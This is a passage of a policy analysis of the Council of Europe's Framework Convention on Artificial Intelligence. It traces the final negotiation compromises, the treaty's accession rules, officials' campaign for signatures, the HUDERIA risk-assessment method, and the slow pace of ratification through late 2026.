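Dunja Mijatović, the Commissioner for Human Rights until the end of that month, had set out a different idea of balance as the talks entered their last stage. According to the Council of Europe, she wanted states to have a duty to protect people from all human rights violations involving AI, "whether these are committed by public or private sector actors", and any exemptions to be necessary and proportionate. She also called for clear criteria for banning unacceptable uses and an explicit right to have a human review automated decisions.

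The final text fell well short of this. It has no shared criteria for bans and no express right to human review, which the zero draft had included. States need not show that a national security exemption is necessary or proportionate. According to Hoxtell, the United States had argued that the treaty should cover national security, so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then use an exemption to avoid its obligations. The Commission had no mandate to agree, and the US gave way.

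The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion in April, a required step before the ministers can adopt a treaty. It approved the draft unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". The Assembly acknowledged that provisions had to be general to be acceptable to such different legal systems, yet it proposed tightening the national security exemption and strengthening the provision on bans. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* adds that the Assembly urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies when they ratified it.

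The Assembly and the Secretary General both wanted the treaty. They disagreed less about its contents than about whether to call its central compromise a strength. Pejčinović Burić had to present the treaty to 46 governments and to the outside states she hoped would join, so it would have been surprising if she had openly regretted the compromise. The ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April with the private-sector clause still in it, and the ministers adopted the treaty in May.

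## Seeking signatures and ratifications, 2024–2026

After the ministers adopted the treaty, the officials needed governments to sign and then ratify it. The treaty's final clauses determined which governments they could usefully ask, and in what order.

### Who can join, and when

Article 30 allows only the EU and the states that took part in the talks to sign the convention. A country that did not take part, such as South Korea or Brazil, must wait for the convention to enter into force and then for an invitation under Article 31 to accede, which means joining in one step without signing first.

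Article 30 requires ratification by five "signatories" for the treaty to enter into force, so the EU's ratification counts as one of the five. Summaries of the rule often refer to five states instead, as Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* does. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month.

Until the convention enters into force, there is no Conference of the Parties, and the Committee of Ministers cannot invite additional states to join. A ratification by Andorra would therefore do more to open the treaty to Brazil than promoting it there.

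### Asking governments

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. Pejčinović Burić, who had less than two weeks left in office, hoped for "the first of many signatures" and for quick ratifications to bring the treaty into force. Eunews reported her appeal alongside an X post in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, celebrated the EU's AI Act "going global". This was awkward for officials who had been presenting the treaty to other continents as more than a European project.

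On 18 September, the day Berset took over, Director General Esposito spoke to the CAI. According to his speaking notes, the Council of Europe's *Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2024), he called on every other state that had negotiated the treaty to sign and ratify it as quickly as possible, and offered the Secretariat's help. He also asked governments to recommend the treaty to others, and said the Secretariat would promote it outside Europe, partly through the UN, the OECD and the African Union.

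Hanne Juncher, the director in charge of the AI work, made the economic case that November. In *AI Policy Summit 2024*, Juncher (2024) said that only a global framework could give companies a level playing field, and that rules need not slow innovation if they were "properly targeted and calibrated". Kleijssen had made a similar argument to doubtful economics ministries. Juncher also said that the treaty's principles applied to both public and private AI systems, but did not mention that the private-sector clause lets a state choose other measures for companies. Later that month she discussed the treaty with the African Union at a meeting in Cairo.

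Deputy Secretary General Berge concentrated on parliaments, which often have to approve a ratification. At an event during the Parliamentary Assembly's spring session, he urged members to help bring the treaty into force quickly (Council of Europe, *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance*, 2025). He repeated the request that December in a speech at the British Parliament in London (Berge, 2025, in *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*). This was a good choice of audience because the United Kingdom had signed on the first day but had not ratified, and ten months later it still had not.

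Several governments signed at summits or during official visits. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Switzerland followed on 27 March, when its communications minister, Albert Rösti, visited Strasbourg (Council of Europe, 2025). North Macedonia signed on 8 May 2026, during a visit by Berset to Skopje. Such occasions give governments a deadline and some publicity, but it is impossible to tell which governments would have signed anyway.

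In Skopje, Berset said that "the next priority is ratification and implementation". MIA's *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Igor Filkov, promised a "thorough pre-ratification analysis" and work to bring national law into line with the convention. Signing requires neither, which helps explain why signatures have come so much faster than ratifications.

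### Berset's case for the treaty

Berset set out his argument most fully in Davos on 20 January 2026, at a lunch during the World Economic Forum (Berset (2026), in *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*). A year earlier, he said, many people had assumed that Europe could lead on rules while the United States and China led on building AI. Since then, Europe had begun to debate simplifying its rules, and people who had helped write them faced sanctions. He feared "a race to the bottom", with governments competing by lowering their standards, though he did not think regulation was collapsing.

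A shared minimum standard is the usual remedy for such a race because it stops countries from gaining by undercutting each other, but it works only if the main competitors accept it. China took no part in the talks, and the United States has not ratified the convention.

Berset mentioned as examples fabricated images from Venezuela and Greenland, and AI tools that digitally undress women and children. Many such tools are private products, so the private-sector clause would leave each government to decide how firmly to act against them.

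He described the treaty as "binding, but flexible", and meant this as a strength, because it has to work in very different legal systems. The declarations that the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces show what the flexibility means in practice:

- **Norway** will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies.
- **The EU** will do the same, through its AI Act.
- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures", which its declaration does not specify.

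The other signatories have not yet declared their choice, so it is too early to say how much the treaty will require of companies overall.

In a 2026 article for TIME magazine, *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, Berset called AI a test of "democratic security", which he defined as security "built on rights, institutions, and law", according to a Council of Europe leaflet that quotes the article. He also argued that laws must cover AI that does not yet exist.

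Council of Europe officials had recent examples of the threat he had in mind. Berge, for example, cited deepfake videos of President Maia Sandu and other politicians during Moldova's parliamentary elections. Article 5 of the treaty addresses this kind of danger by requiring parties to have measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. Describing the treaty in terms of security may also interest ministries that would ignore a human rights treaty. But the treaty has exemptions for defence and national security, so it would do little about how armies and intelligence services themselves use AI.

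Berset also told his Davos audience that "companies cannot stand aside". In early October 2026 the Council of Europe and Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). Its stated purpose is to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Microsoft was among the companies that exchanged letters with Jagland in 2017. The agreement may help put the treaty's principles into practice, but it brings entry into force no closer because companies cannot join the treaty.

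### Tools that any state can use

The Secretariat could also offer governments practical help, mainly through HUDERIA, the method for assessing an AI system's risks that the CAI had separated from the treaty in 2023. The committee adopted it in November 2024. An organisation that uses it works through four steps:

1. It examines the system's purpose, design and setting for signs of risk, and decides how much further assessment the system needs.
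2. It consults the people whom the system may affect.
3. It judges how serious each possible harm is, including how many people it would affect, whether it could be undone and how likely it is.
4. It draws up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, and makes a way for people to complain.

The CAI adopted a set of structured questions for the first step at its last plenary, in November 2025 (Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025)). The Council of Europe also trains people to use the method. According to Hoxtell, a session in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries, and smaller member states had already used the organisation's help in applying the method.

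Berge presented HUDERIA in Seoul on 2 December 2025, at a summit that three international standards bodies had organised for about 300 senior figures. Engineers already had standards for testing and measuring AI systems, and he argued that the treaty gave this work a legal basis and that HUDERIA turned human rights into procedures engineers could follow (Berge, in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*). He said the training was open to partners in Asia, Africa and the Americas, because responsible AI should not be "a regional luxury".

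Berset ended by encouraging "all states" to sign and ratify. His South Korean hosts could do neither because their country had not negotiated the treaty. A Korean delegation had, however, spoken at a CAI hearing about Korea's new AI law. Berset was similarly imprecise at UN headquarters in New York, where he called the treaty "open to the world", though it is not yet open to most countries.

Any government can use HUDERIA now, which gives the Secretariat something to offer countries that cannot yet join the convention and a reason to stay in touch with them. A government can also have the method and the training without accepting any obligations. Hoxtell sees HUDERIA as a possible way to attract new signatories, but names no country that signed because of it and was unsure whether funding for the training would continue.

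### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatures, from fifteen member states, five non-member states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified.

| When they signed | Member states | Non-member states | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Israel, United States | EU |
| Rest of 2024 | Montenegro | – | – |
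| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay | – |
| January–October 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | – | – |

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the convention in its own name. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued that the EU should join as a body because the AI Act had already harmonised its rules. The EU ratified the convention eleven months later, during the foreign ministers' meeting in Chișinău, with Berset present (Council of Europe, 2026).

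If the 27 EU member states continue to leave the treaty to the EU, at most ten more countries can sign it: four of the other 19 Council of Europe members (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye) and six non-members that negotiated it (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru). The officials' main task is now to turn existing signatures into ratifications.

The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The fourth can come from any other signatory, inside or outside Europe. The size of the country does not matter, so Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough. The legal threshold is low, and if those four met it, the treaty would be in force without binding any major AI power except the EU.

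Signing is also weak evidence of commitment to the treaty's values. Georgia signed on the first day, but in February 2025 Berset's office reported his concern about the Georgian government's law on "foreign influence".

### Does the treaty have the whole G7?

The leaflet that quotes Berset's TIME article also advertises "21 signatories including all G7 members". Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed, while France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

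The claim is partly right. Under EU law, a treaty that the EU concludes also binds its member states, so the three countries will have to respect this one wherever the EU has the power to act. In that respect they have gone further than the other four, none of which has ratified. But the leaflet treats the EU inconsistently, as a single signatory in the total of 21 and as a stand-in for its members in the reference to the G7. "All G7 members have signed or are covered by the EU's signature" would be accurate.

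In Skopje, Berset used the more generous way of counting when he called North Macedonia the 46th country to join. This added the EU's 27 member states to the 19 states that had signed by then, none of which had ratified.

### How slow is this?

The Budapest Convention opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, after two years and seven months. It needed five ratifications, three of them from member states, a rule almost identical to the AI Convention's. Convention 108 opened for signature in January 1981 and needed ratifications from five member states. It entered into force in October 1985, after four years and eight months.

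To match the pace of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the AI Convention would have to enter into force by April 2027. Because of the three-month wait before entry into force, it would need all four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. The Budapest Convention had four ratifications at the same age, while the AI Convention has one. The AI Convention is therefore very likely to be slower, but it has until May 2029 to match Convention 108. Its record so far is disappointing for a treaty that the 2023 summit called a priority, though not unusual for the organisation.

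The Swiss government announced in early 2025 that it would regulate AI cautiously, with business interests in mind. Swissinfo reported then that parliament would receive proposed changes to the law by the end of 2026, and that amending laws such as the data protection law could take several more months. Switzerland might have been expected to join early, since both Berset and the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, are Swiss. In Davos, Berset said he looked forward to the Swiss ratification.

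The Council of Europe marked the treaty's second anniversary with a conference at ETH Zurich on 7 September 2026. The programme covered Switzerland's path towards implementing and ratifying it. On the timetable Swissinfo described, Switzerland would not ratify before 2027, too late to help the treaty match the Budapest Convention.

### The United States and the risk of a European treaty

The United States signed the AI Convention under President Biden. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had set rules for federal agencies similar to those the treaty would require. At the Paris summit, on the day Canada and Japan signed the convention, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to endorse the summit's non-binding declaration. The American signature still stands, but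 it does not oblige the United States to ratify.

In November 2025 the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), the Berlin think tank that published Hoxtell's report, judged it "highly unlikely" that the US would ratify the convention under Trump. GPPi based this judgement on a single interview, with a government participant in the negotiations, but the administration's conduct also suggests that ratification is unlikely.

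Hoxtell expected the treaty to get enough ratifications to enter into force, but thought the greater danger was that it would become "a purely European instrument with global aspirations but little legitimacy", which looked more likely than it had in 2022. The interviews also raised doubts about the Council of Europe's capacity to promote the treaty. The organisation is less visible than the European Commission in debates on AI, and Russia's expulsion in 2022 made its budget problems worse.

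However, Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon had shown interest in becoming observers, and Hoxtell credits the CAI's outreach in Latin America with Uruguay's signature. If a few important states ratified, others might follow to get a seat in the Conference of the Parties, where the first members will write the rules of procedure. A policy brief from the institute, GPPi (2026), puts more weight on what happens after states join, arguing that success depends on whether HUDERIA and the follow-up mechanisms turn broad principles into practice.

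Berset's Davos speech came two months after Hoxtell's report and reads like an answer to it, though he did not mention the institute. He said the treaty was "built not just for Europe" but for every country that wanted AI to work for people. The later leaflet contains a stronger claim, that there is "a global framework in place". The signatures of Canada, Japan and Uruguay partly support the word "global", but the framework is not yet in place because the treaty is not in force.

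Hoxtell had urged the EU to ratify quickly, and it did so within six months. Four countries have signed since the report appeared, all of them members of the Council of Europe: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania.
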